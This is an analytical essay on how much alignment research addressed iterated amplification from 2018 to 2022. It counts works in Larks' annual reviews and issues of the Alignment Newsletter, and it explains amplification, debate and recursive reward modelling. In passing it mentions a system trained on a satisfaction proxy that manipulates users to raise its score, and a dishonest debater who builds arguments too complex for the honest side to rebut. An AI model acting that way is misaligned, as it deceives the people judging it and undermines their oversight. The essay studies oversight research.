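# How much alignment research was on iterated amplification, 2018–2022: what literature reviews, a newsletter and researcher overviews show

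## What iterated amplification is, and what counts as work on it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided. Its main author was Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when the first experiments came out, and in 2018 it was a prominent research agenda in AI alignment. People often say that it had faded by 2022. That claim is hard to check against the records of the time because amplification has several closely related methods, some of them invented by the same people, and whether a tally rises or falls can depend on whether it includes them.

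Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their users intend. When nobody can write the goal as a formula, developers usually train the system on people's demonstrations of the task or their ratings of its attempts. This fails when the task is too complex for a person to demonstrate or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of economic policy and the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough information to judge a decision. Waiting for the results takes years, and training on a convenient proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, can produce a system that manipulates users to raise the score. Rohin Shah's survey talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* illustrates the limit with Go. AlphaGo once played a winning move that no human would have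 chosen, which it could do because the rules of Go determined its reward. Training only on human ratings of its moves would have given it no incentive to play that move.

### The procedure

Iterated amplification uses a person, whom Christiano and colleagues call H, and a model, X. H receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, but can give parts of it to copies of X. H writes a sub-question, X answers it, and H uses that answer to write the next one. After a fixed number of rounds, H puts together a reply to the original question. This is the amplification step, because H with several copies of X can answer more than X alone. In the distillation step, developers train X to give the same reply from the original question alone. The improved X then becomes H's assistant, and the two steps repeat. Ajeya Cotra named the scheme *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (IDA) in a guest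 post.

At the start X is untrained and its sub-answers are noise, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. With X's help on simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, X learns these in turn, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the work, used network security to illustrate how a task might be split. A person could divide "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. Further splitting would eventually reach questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

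The method's power is supposed to come from how quickly small judgements add up over rounds of training. Suppose that every question splits into five sub-questions and that the splitting goes three levels below the original. One answer then draws on 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 small judgements, but nobody has to make all 156 each time. After the first round of training, X stands in for one unaided judgement. In the second round, H makes one judgement and consults X five times, so X learns to reproduce an answer that rests on 1 + 5 = 6 judgements. The third round gives 1 + (5 × 6) = 31 and the fourth gives 1 + (5 × 31) = 156, while H does the same modest amount of work in every round. With ten levels below the original question, the figure passes 12 million, which is why Christiano and colleagues describe the end product as approximating "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

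Errors can build up across the 156 judgements. If each judgement were right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, and a single error anywhere spoiled the result, the final answer would be right only about one time in five. Real errors may do less damage, because H can notice that two sub-answers contradict each other and throw them out. But the method depends on errors staying small as they pass up the tree, and on people being able to split hard questions into useful pieces.

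### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop in 2018 on five toy problems from computer science. One was to apply a given reshuffling of 64 items up to 64 times and say where a particular item ends up. Another was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes and 128 one-way links. The other three were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the root of a tree. A hard-coded algorithm stood in for H. In the reshuffling task, it split the problem of applying the shuffle 2*k* times into applying it *k* times and then applying it *k* times to the result.

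In ordinary supervised learning, the comparison method, the model is given the correct answer to every question. The model trained by amplification was given only the pieces each question was split into, without the correct answers. It still learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. It also needed far less from the expert. Depending on the task, it took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, compared with tens of millions of worked examples for supervised learning.

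That saving is real but easy to overrate, because these toy problems can be split by a short fixed rule, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. They showed that the training loop can run stably with no outside measure of success, but said the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real-world questions. In 2018, OpenAI called the idea "in its very early stages" and said it planned to involve human participants later.

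### Factored cognition

The non-profit Ought, which later changed direction, studied that assumption. Its *Factored Cognition* uses the term for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and presents this as a central part of Christiano's scheme. The hypothesis is that such a tree of small tasks can do anything one would want an AI system to do. Researchers can investigate it without training a model, by having other people play X.

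Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* described the hypothesis as controversial. Many people have the intuition that thinking requires holding a large context in mind at once, and flashes of insight that a series of people working for a few minutes each could not reproduce. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 paper offers a partial reply. It says the collaboration does not have to be efficient, because a team that does even 10% better than a single copy of X already gives X something to learn from. This addresses the concern about inefficiency, but it does less to address the concern that some questions cannot be broken into parts at all, because on those questions the team would do no better than a single copy.

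### Debate, recursive reward modelling and scalable oversight

In debate, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, based on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the line of argument that the two systems chose to dispute, rather than every consideration about every destination.

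Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they devoted a section of their paper to why the two are nearly equivalent. Their argument uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. It can be defined through adversarial games of polynomial length, which resemble debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which resembles amplification. They therefore expected the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

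The practical differences are larger. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each sub-question and learns from each step, while in a debate the systems defend a position throughout and learn from the verdict on the whole exchange. Debate can also be shallower. Amplification needs a tree about ten levels deep to find the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing them in pairs, but a debate needs only one side to name a place and the other to try to name a better one. Debate also has its own failure mode. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a debater on the wrong side can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no short rebuttal.

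Researchers still treated debate and iterated amplification as closely related. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists factored cognition and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as the two proposals closest to debate. Barnes, then at OpenAI, introduced debate on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "pretty closely related to IDA".

Recursive reward modelling came from DeepMind. Ordinary reward modelling trains one model to predict how a person would rate an outcome, then trains an agent to score well on those predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed repeating this in stages, with agents from one stage helping the person rate the agent at the next. For example, if an agent is writing a fantasy novel, the person would have to read a whole draft to rate it. Assistant agents already trained on narrower jobs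 help by summarising the plot, following the characters' development and checking the grammar. Leike and colleagues said the method could be regarded as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. They left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from stage to stage, which is the same problem as with the 156 judgements.

"Scalable oversight" names the wider problem and, by extension, the family of methods for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The 2022 paper's list of candidate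 techniques has separate entries for debate and for plain conversation with a model, but amplification, which had its own paper in 2018, shares the entry "Self-Critique, Amplification and Recursive Reward Modeling".

Authors had good reason to group these methods, since all of them try to extend a person's judgement by having AI systems do part of the judging. Christiano and Dario Amodei also co-wrote both the amplification and debate papers. Shah put amplification and debate together in his review, under techniques that scale to superhuman abilities, and in his talk he named recursive reward modelling alongside them.

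### The narrow count and the wide count

The grouping makes a tally harder, though, so two counts are needed. The narrow count includes only works or people concerned with iterated amplification itself, or with factored cognition as a test of it. The wide count adds debate, recursive reward modelling and all other work on scalable oversight. Christiano and colleagues' experiment belongs in both. Irving and colleagues' debate paper has a section on amplification, but it counts only as wide because it proposes debate.

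Work on recursive reward modelling goes in the wide count, unless it is presented as a study of amplification. There is a case for putting it in the narrow count. The researchers who proposed recursive reward modelling called it an instance of amplification, and the 2018 amplification paper had already suggested learning a reward function from the person and assistants together. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise describes it as reward learning on "an amplified version" of the agent. But then almost any scheme in which models help to supervise models would also have a claim to inclusion, and the narrow count would depend on how broadly someone interprets the word "amplification".

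On a later page, also titled *Factored Cognition*, Ought recommends splitting tasks in the same way to make the reasoning of large language models explicit, so that people can supervise the steps. The narrow count excludes work done only for that purpose.

The experiment in Bowman and colleagues' paper is easier to classify. People answered difficult exam and reading-comprehension questions by chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. This is scalable oversight but not amplification, because nobody split the questions into a tree of subquestions or retrained the model on the results.

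If both the narrow and wide counts fell, researchers were losing interest in the whole problem of supervising systems beyond human judgement. If only the narrow count fell, they kept the problem but moved to other methods, or kept much the same methods under a new name. Renaming is possible, given how Bowman and colleagues arranged their list. Misclassification is also possible. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* notes that people who did not work on the agenda directly were often confused about it, so they might well have had trouble deciding what belonged to it.

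### What "decline" could mean

Even with the boundary fixed, at least three quantities could have gone down.

The simplest measure is the number of outputs, meaning papers, reports and substantial forum posts. A decline means that the same source, using the same criteria, lists fewer amplification outputs in later years than in earlier ones. Outputs vary greatly in size, but each counts as one. The 2018 amplification paper has three authors, for example, while Bowman and colleagues' paper has more than forty. Outputs also appear some time after the work is done, so a group that drops a topic in January may still publish on it in the autumn.

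The number of people working on amplification is probably closer to what most readers have in mind when they hear that the agenda has faded. Ideally, this would be measured in full-time equivalents, so that two people at half time count as one. Author lists are a poor guide because they don't show how much of the year each person spent on the work, and they miss anyone who worked on the topic without publishing.

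Amplification's share is the number of outputs or people working on it divided by the total that the same source lists. The share can fall while the agenda grows. Suppose a review lists 50 outputs one year, 10 of them on amplification, and 150 three years later, 12 of them on amplification. The number of amplification outputs has risen by a fifth, but their share has dropped from 20% to 8%. Whether this counts as a decline depends on whether one cares about the amount of work or its place in the field.

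Amplification's share of the research also depends heavily on what a source leaves out. Shah's review drew on roughly 500 articles and linked to more than 300 of them, but barely touched interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because he had not been following it. If he had, amplification's share of that year's literature would look smaller. In May 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mapped the problems named in nine research agendas. Scalable oversight is one of five problems on the OpenAI list and does not appear by name on the other eight. Taken as a measure of effort, that map would make amplification look marginal in a year when it was supposed to be prominent. A share is therefore informative only when compared with another from the same source, compiled in the same way.

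## Larks' annual literature reviews, 2018–2021

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed each year's AI safety research from 2016 to 2021. The forum is a discussion site for people who want their charitable giving to do as much good as possible. Because one person compiled every edition for the same purpose, the shares from different years are reasonably comparable. In the reviews, amplification drops and then partly recovers between 2018 and 2020. But even the wide count never exceeds seven works in a year, so changing one or two debatable labels is enough to change the direction of the trend.

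### What Larks set out to review

Larks had a background in institutional investment and wrote for donors who were deciding which organisation to support. Larks planned to compare what each organisation had produced during the year with its budget, roughly as a securities analyst compares companies. The reviews were therefore arranged by organisation and gave most attention to groups that might need a donor's money. A final section covered other research, though Larks warned that there had been no time to read much of it.

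The reviewing year ran from December to November. The 2021 edition gives the exact dates as 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021, and in 2018 and 2019 Larks tried to include papers from the previous December. Some editions also include earlier papers that Larks thought the previous one had missed, such as a May 2017 paper in the 2018 edition and a 2019 debate paper in the 2020 edition.

Larks looked for work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and alignment is only part of that work. The 2019 edition has entries on deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives, replacing soybeans in animal feed, and household debt after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The 2018 edition has one on a modification that adds superintelligence to the computer game *Civilization V*. All of these count towards the total used to calculate amplification's share.

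Larks may also have undercounted amplification in particular. Larks preferred papers because they are easier to assess than other kinds of activity, but noted in 2018 that Ought, the non-profit testing factored cognition, was not focused on publishing them. Christiano set out much of his thinking in blog posts, which Larks admitted to not having followed closely. The 2018 edition describes one of these posts, on universality and security amplification, but only lists another, on improving a system's worst-case performance, among its sources.

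From 2019 Larks gave each work a hashtag so that readers could search by topic. Larks called the tags "un-scientifically-chosen" and advised searching for several, since a work might fit more than one category. Of the 19 tags listed in 2019, only five were also listed in both 2020 and 2021: Amplification, Agent Foundations, Forecasting, Overview and Strategy. Value Learning was added in 2020 and may have been used for some works that would otherwise have been tagged Amplification. Debate and scalable oversight never had their own tags.

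### The counts

The 2019 edition has 93 tagged entries, one of which is an accidental duplicate. Two carry the Amplification tag:

- *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, by Owain Evans, William Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller, describes three projects for researchers who want to work on the method. They cover splitting up mathematical problems, splitting up computer programs, and deciding how much computation each question deserves.
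- *AI Safety Debate and Its Applications*, by Vojta Kovarik and colleagues, came out of a research camp. It introduces debate and extends the image-recognition experiment from the original debate paper.

Two of the 93 works (2.2%) are on amplification, but most of the 93 have nothing to do with training AI systems. Only 21 have a tag for technical safety research: eight for machine-learning safety, five for AI theory, four for methods that infer what people want from their behaviour, two for amplification, one for agent foundations and one for reinforcement learning. Amplification makes up almost 10% of that group and has twice as many works as agent foundations, the mathematical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amplification's share of all works is therefore comparable between years only if the mix of other subjects stays roughly the same.

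In 2020 Larks tagged five works out of about 108, or 4.6%. Two are about debate: Kovařík and Ryan Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* and a piece by Beth Barnes and Christiano. The third is Chi Nguyen's explanation of Christiano's agenda, which Larks credited to both of them because Christiano had added comments throughout. The other two came from Ought. Saunders and colleagues wrote about its work on factored cognition, and Jungwon Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote about its forecasting tools.

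Larks' tag covers more than the narrow count but less than the wide count. After recoding, three of the seven tagged works belong in the narrow count, three on debate belong only in the wide count, and one on forecasting tools belongs in neither.

| Year | Work tagged Amplification | Subject | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller | Projects on amplification | Yes | Yes |
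| 2019 | Kovarik and colleagues | Debate | No | Yes |
| 2020 | Kovařík and Carey | Debate | No | Yes |
| 2020 | Nguyen and Christiano | Explanation of amplification | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Debate | No | Yes |
| 2020 | Saunders and colleagues | Factored cognition | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | Byun and Stuhlmüller | Forecasting tools | No | No |

The 2018 edition has no tags, so its figures come from coding the entries by hand. It describes about 90 works, and four of them belong in the narrow count:

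- the OpenAI amplification paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei;
- Christiano's post on universality and security amplification;
- Stuhlmüller's presentation of factored cognition;
- an exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI set out his objections to Christiano's proposal.

Yudkowsky doubted that a group of aligned assistants would itself be aligned, and thought that finding a way to combine them that guaranteed this would be about as hard as solving alignment directly. He thought any loss of alignment would compound with each round of amplification. He also argued that some problems need one long chain of thought, which extra assistants cannot supply, and that the scheme would need too much human labour to be practical. The exchange counts as work on amplification because it critiques the method.

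The wide count for 2018 adds three works. Two are the original papers on debate and recursive reward modelling. In the third, Evans and colleagues asked people to judge difficult estimates and political claims, first quickly and then with more time, and tried to predict the slow judgements from the quick ones. This might reduce the human time needed to train a system on careful judgement, so the paper fits the wide definition, though only loosely. A short post by Wei Dai, which generalises what Larks called "Christiano-like" strategies, could arguably be included too. The 2018 wide count is six, seven or eight, depending on whether Evans and colleagues' paper and Dai's post count.

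| Year | Works listed | Tagged Amplification | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 90 | No tags | 4 (4.4%) | 7 (7.8%) |
| 2019 | 93 | 2 (2.2%) | 1 (1.1%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| 2020 | About 108 | 5 (4.6%) | At least 2 (1.9%) | At least 4 (3.7%) |
| 2021, FHI and GovAI only | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2018 and 2019 figures come from going through every entry. The 2020 figures are minimums because they come from recoding only the five tagged works and one other doubtful case. The 2021 row is not a total because it covers only Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had been part of FHI until that year.

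It does allow a like-for-like comparison with FHI in earlier years, when the governance researchers were still there. FHI's section had no amplification works among nine in 2018, none among eight in 2019 and two among 23 in 2020. The two successor groups had none among 15 in 2021. If two amplification works were placed at random among the 38 works from 2020 and 2021, both would fall in 2020 about 36% of the time. FHI was never the centre of this research, and the 2018 amplification works came mostly from OpenAI and Ought.

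### Works that could have gone either way

The hardest 2019 paper to classify is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI. They argued that alignment researchers need to understand human judgement better, since a method that relies on people's answers inherits their biases. Larks described the article as "quite focused on Amplification" but tagged it Strategy rather than Amplification. Larks also complained that it tied the need for social scientists too closely to debate. It belongs in the wide count because of its emphasis on debate, which brings that count to three for 2019.

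Christiano's talk on the alignment landscape raises a similar difficulty. Larks tagged it Overview and found it interesting partly because it showed how amplification follows from Christiano's picture of the whole problem. Neither count includes the talk because it mainly surveys the field. Someone who wanted to count everything that explained the agenda in 2019 could reasonably include it, especially as the narrow count for 2020 includes Nguyen's explanation. Adding the talk would raise the narrow count for 2019 from one to two and remove the absolute increase from 2019 to 2020.

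Searching the text for the word "amplification" would create the opposite problem. Larks used it when reviewing an experiment on AI systems that learn to cooperate with people, and again in 2020 when discussing a paper on the economics of data-efficient machine learning, but both times only to note that the findings might matter to people interested in amplification.

The doubtful case in 2020 outside the tagged works is OpenAI's research on summarisation by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, which Larks tagged Value Learning. They trained a language model to write better summaries by having people compare pairs of them, which is ordinary reward modelling. The wide count as defined here excludes this research because the people comparing summaries had no AI assistants and could check a summary by reading the original post. A looser definition would include it, because recursive reward modelling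 is built from this kind of training.

The tag on Byun and Stuhlmüller's piece reflects the organisation, Ought, more than the research. Larks had good reason to connect Ought with amplification, having written in 2019, "I think of them as basically testing Paul Christiano's ideas". But by 2020 Ought was also building tools to help people make forecasts, and building such tools does not test factored cognition, even if the tools use task-splitting. In 2019 Larks tagged one entry in Ought's section, a list of open problems compiled by Mati Roy, simply as Ought, which was not on the list of hashtags.

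The 2019 total leaves out some of Ought's research on factored cognition, because Larks discussed it in the introduction to Ought's section and did not give it a tagged entry. Larks explained that Ought had moved from asking teams to produce answers piece by piece to asking them to evaluate existing answers in the same way. Larks' impression was that the earlier approach had disappointed, partly because the trees of sub-questions had become extremely large. Ought had also tried using GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in place of the people answering the sub-questions. This work took up much of a year for the organisation most devoted to factored cognition.

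### How much the small numbers can show

On Larks' own tags, amplification's share more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, from 2 works in 93 to 5 in 108. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if nothing had really changed. Put all 201 works in one pile, seven of them tagged Amplification, and deal 93 at random to 2019. The probability that 2019 receives exactly *x* of the seven is

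C(93, *x*) × C(108, 7 − *x*) / C(201, 7),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This comes to 0.012 for no tagged works, 0.075 for one and 0.202 for two. Together they make 0.29, so chance alone would give 2019 two or fewer of the seven about 29% of the time. If a gap in either direction would have been equally interesting, the figure is 45%. Researchers commonly ask for less than 5% before they treat a difference as more than luck.

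Even this result probably overstates the evidence for a trend, because the test treats the seven works as independent. Christiano was a credited author on two of the five from 2020, and Ought produced another two. One decision by one small group could change the total by as much as the whole apparent trend.

Reclassifying two papers has a similar effect. Larks noted that Kovařík and Carey's debate paper dated from the very end of 2019 and was missed in the previous year's review. Counting it in 2019 makes the two shares almost equal. If Irving and Askell's article is also counted as amplification, which Larks' description of it would justify, the share falls slightly instead of rising.

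| Treatment of the doubtful works | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Larks' own tags | 2 of 93 (2.2%) | 5 of 108 (4.6%) |
| Kovařík and Carey moved to 2019 | 3 of 94 (3.2%) | 4 of 107 (3.7%) |
| The same, with Irving and Askell added | 4 of 94 (4.3%) | 4 of 107 (3.7%) |
| Larks' own tags, with Stiennon and colleagues added | 2 of 93 (2.2%) | 6 of 108 (5.6%) |

The last row is the most favourable to growth, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size in that direction about 19% of the time.

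The drop after 2018 is the reviews' best evidence of a decline. The narrow count fell from 4 of 90 works in 2018 to 3 of the 201 that Larks listed over the next two years, and the wide count went from 7 of 90 to 7 of 201. If the underlying rate had stayed constant, a drop at least this large would occur about 14% of the time for the narrow count and 10% for the wide count. This is suggestive at most, particularly since 2018 stood out only after the counting was done. The 2020 counts are minimums, and any missing works would weaken the evidence further.

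The 2018 and 2020 figures are also hard to compare, because the 2018 figures come from hand-coding and the 2020 figures started from Larks' tags. Larks later tagged works on debate as Amplification, and in 2018 called the original debate paper an extension of Christiano's project. So Larks would probably have tagged at least five works in 2018, the four in the narrow count plus the debate paper. That would make the tagged series roughly 5 in 90 for 2018, 2 in 93 for 2019 and 5 in 108 for 2020. On this reading, there was less work on amplification in 2019, and by 2020 it had returned to about its 2018 level.

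Larks' opinions of the works are consistent with the 2018 drop. In 2018 Larks judged seven papers excellent overall, including OpenAI's amplification paper and its debate paper. In 2019 Larks gave nine works that verdict, none of them on amplification or debate. This could mean that the agenda had lost momentum, or only that its founding papers had already come out in 2018. The narrow-count works of the next two years were a list of projects, an explanation of the agenda and a piece on factored cognition from Ought. Such works would be normal for an agenda moving from its first proposal to the slower work of testing it, but also for one running out of new results.

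The missing total for 2021 matters less than it might seem, because the numbers are small. If Larks again listed about 108 works, a fall from five tagged works to none would have had about a 3% probability by chance, which would be reasonable evidence of decline. A fall to one would have had about an 11% probability, which is too high to be reasonable evidence. The number would have had to reach 13 to be convincing evidence of growth, so anything from 1 to 12 would be compatible with no change since 2020. Larks used every tag on the 2019 list at least once, so the presence of Amplification on the 2021 list suggests, but does not prove, that at least one work carried it that year. If so, Larks' 2021 tags could not establish a decline from 2020 on their own.

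### Ought's spending

Larks also recorded budgets, which roughly measure effort regardless of how much an organisation publishes. In 2019 MIRI spent $6 million but had two entries in its own section, because it had decided to keep most of its results private. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group studying a range of threats, spent $250,000 and had three entries.

Ought is the only organisation in the reviews whose budget went mainly on amplification. It spent $0.5 million in 2018. Larks first put its 2019 spending at $1.0 million, then raised the figure to $1.2 million a year later. Ought planned to spend about $2.5 million in 2020 but spent $1.2 million. Using the revised 2019 figure, its spending more than doubled in 2019, when the number of amplification works fell, and was flat in 2020, when the number of tagged works rose. Using the original figure, spending rose by a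 fifth in 2020.

Ought missed its 2020 target by half, but it does not seem to have run out of money. At the end of 2019 it had about $1.8 million in cash and pledges, enough for about nine months of its planned budget or a year and a half at the rate it actually spent. It may have hired more slowly than it hoped, held money back in case donations dried up, or been changing direction. We can't tell which from these figures, though Ought did later change direction, for reasons its staff explained themselves.

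By 2020 some of the $1.2 million was also paying for forecasting tools, so Ought probably spent less on amplification in the narrow sense than in 2019. How much less depends on how it divided its staff's time. OpenAI, a far larger organisation, also worked on amplification and ran the 2018 experiment, but Larks gave no figure for what it spent on safety research, let alone on amplification.

Larks became more inclined to donate to Ought over this period. Larks wrote the conclusions of the 2018 and 2019 editions in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. In 2018 Larks concluded that Ought seemed very valuable but needed money slightly less than some other groups, and was torn about donating. A year later Larks planned to give, despite having recorded a dip in publications in 2019. Larks argued that negative results deserved credit too, because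 if Christiano was wrong about the whole idea it would be useful to find out sooner.

### Why the series stops

There is no edition for 2022. Larks had mentioned that the field was growing every year and that the reading had to fit around a full-time job, both of which would have made another edition harder to write. By 2021 Larks was also telling readers to assume a conflict of interest for any organisation under review, because there were so many, some of them confidential. Such conflicts are uncomfortable for someone advising donors and may be why the series stopped, although that is an inference from the timing.

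The last reviewing year ended on 30 November 2021, so evidence on whether amplification had faded by 2022 has to come from records kept after that date.

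## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018–2022

Rohin Shah sent the first issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* on 9 April 2018 and the last in July 2022. He published 173 issues, most of them weekly, summarising new papers and posts on AI alignment and often giving his opinion of them. The newsletter includes almost eight months that Larks' reviews don't cover.

Amplification and its close relatives appear in the titles of four issues. Three came out within two months of each other around the start of 2020, and the fourth in January 2021. The titles are weak evidence of how much research people were doing, or whether it was declining, because over the same years Shah was covering fewer items and relying more on his own idea of what mattered.

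### How Shah compiled it

Shah wrote mainly for technical safety researchers, to tell them what was worth reading. In 2019 he estimated that each issue took him about 15 hours, and two other researchers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, wrote some of the summaries. The newsletter had 889 subscribers by then, but Shah thought technical safety and strategy researchers could account for only 100 to 200 of them.

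He also kept a public spreadsheet of the items, and suggested that readers think of the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. Each row gives a work's title, authors, year, newsletter issue and subject category, such as "Adversarial examples" or "Agent foundations". Many rows also have a summary and Shah's opinion, but others are only links. In 2019 he expected the research to grow beyond what he had time to summarize, and planned to keep adding links even then. Counting only the rows with summaries would therefore measure what Shah thought worth explaining, rather than everything he noticed.

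Even the links leave out a lot of work. Shah said he often skipped good work in agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. He called Larks' 2020 review "a stark demonstration of how much work doesn't get covered in this newsletter", and had said nearly the same about the previous edition. Shah concentrated on technical alignment, with some governance and general progress in AI, while Larks covered organisations working on existential risk of every kind. Amplification should therefore make up a larger share of Shah's items than of Larks', even if both included the same amplification papers.

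### Christiano's sequence in the early issues

Issue 7, in May 2018, summarised Yudkowsky's objections to amplification and Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky worried that aligned assistants might not be aligned as a group. Christiano replied that he was optimistic because no optimisation pressure would push the group towards misalignment. Yudkowsky also asked how assistants who understood only arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano thought this was an empirical disagreement that experiments might settle.

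That autumn the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, began publishing several long series of posts, and Shah gave them their own headings. *Alignment Newsletter 31* has one for the "Embedded agency sequence", on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. At least five issues from that autumn and winter have a section headed "Iterated amplification sequence", for posts in a series by Christiano. They include these entries:

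- *The Steering Problem* asks how to get useful work out of a system that has human-level abilities.
- *Prosaic AI alignment* argues that developers might plausibly build artificial general intelligence soon, using methods much like existing ones.
- *Corrigibility* describes an agent that helps its operator even with changes to the agent itself, such as correcting mistakes in its design.
- *The reward engineering problem* asks how an overseer can reward an agent so that an agent seeking high reward behaves well.
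- *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* is the 2018 paper on the five toy problems.

Only the last is directly about amplification. The reward engineering post is close, because it assumes an overseer smarter than the agent, and Shah explained that a person helped by AI tools could be that overseer in the distillation step. The other three set out Christiano's wider view of alignment. Counting everything under the heading would give five entries, but counting only those about amplification would give one or two. Counting by heading would also leave out debate and recursive reward modelling, because the heading is named after one series of posts and covers only that series.

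Another issue from this period, *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*, includes an entry that clearly belongs in the narrow count. It summarises a proposal to train a system to imitate a person's explicit, step-by-step reasoning over a short time, then use iterated amplification to exceed what the person could do alone.

The series raised the early counts without much new research behind it. Christiano had written many of the posts years before; *Prosaic AI alignment*, for example, dates from 2016. The forum's index of posts on *Iterated Amplification* dates *Capability amplification* to 20 January 2019 and *Security amplification* to 6 February 2019, although both had appeared on Christiano's blog in 2016. The newsletter also covered the 2018 experiment late, in the same issue as a report by Eric Drexler that came out in January 2019. Anyone counting entries by issue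 date would see a burst of amplification work that winter, then a drop when the series ended. Sorting the spreadsheet by year of publication would help only if the rows gave the original dates rather than those of republication.

### Amplification in the issue titles

Until April 2019, the issues had only numbers as titles on the Alignment Forum. From issue 54 onwards, the titles also describe one or two of the items inside. Anyone can count these 120 titles by subject without knowing which heading Shah used. They are a small and selective sample of the contents, because Shah chose the items he thought would most interest his readers. The table groups the titles by year, with each year starting on the newsletter's anniversary.

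| Period | Issues | Titles | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to early April 2020 | 54–93 | 40 | 2 (5.0%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| April 2020 to April 2021 | 94–144 | 51 | 0 | 1 (2.0%) |
| April 2021 to July 2022 | 145–173 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The first of the four, issue 79, presents recursive reward modelling as an alignment technique that works with deep reinforcement learning. The issue came out about a year after Leike and colleagues proposed the method. It counts only towards the wide count.

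Issue 81 is about universality, an idea from Christiano's work on amplification. A large tree of people who answer sub-questions and oversee a simpler AI system is universal if it has all the information that the system has, so the system cannot exploit a fact its overseer has missed. Amplification is meant to approximate such a tree, so the issue belongs in the narrow count. Issue 86, on improving debate and factored cognition through experiments with people, also belongs there.

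Issue 132 discusses complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate, the failure that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Issue 130 went out on 24 December 2020, so at one issue a week, issue 132 would have gone out in early January 2021. Counting issues by calendar year would therefore place work from 2020 in 2021.

The fall from three titles to one to none is weak evidence of a decline. If four titles were spread at random over the 120 issues, the first 40 issues would contain at least three of them about 11% of the time, and the last 29 would contain none about a third of the time.

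The trend also depends on how years are counted. Anniversary years show a fall throughout, while calendar years show a rise in 2020 followed by a fall. Issue 84 went out on 29 January 2020, which puts issue 79 close to New Year, issue 81 in early January and issue 86 in mid-February. By calendar year, the second half of 2019 therefore has at most one of the four titles, and 2020 has two or three.

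Two other issue titles from the middle period could also count. The title of issue 102 refers to Evan Hubinger's list of full proposals for AI alignment, which includes several built on amplification, as well as debate and recursive reward modelling. The title of issue 141 refers to Ajeya Cotra's case for practising alignment work on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and other large models. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on tasks where a model might already do better than the people supervising it. This is scalable oversight, although the title doesn't use the term.

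Adding both to the wide count would raise the middle period to three titles in 51, or 5.9%, close to the 7.5% of the year before. There would still be none after April 2021. With six titles instead of four, the last 29 issues would have none about 18% of the time by chance alone.

A growing share of the titles were about large language models or the effects of making models bigger. By a rough count, these were the subject of 2 of the first 40 titles (5%), 8 of the next 51 (16%) and 7 of the last 29 (24%). The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version read by Robert Miles, dates the final issue to 21 July 2022. That issue's highlights include DeepMind's December 2021 paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

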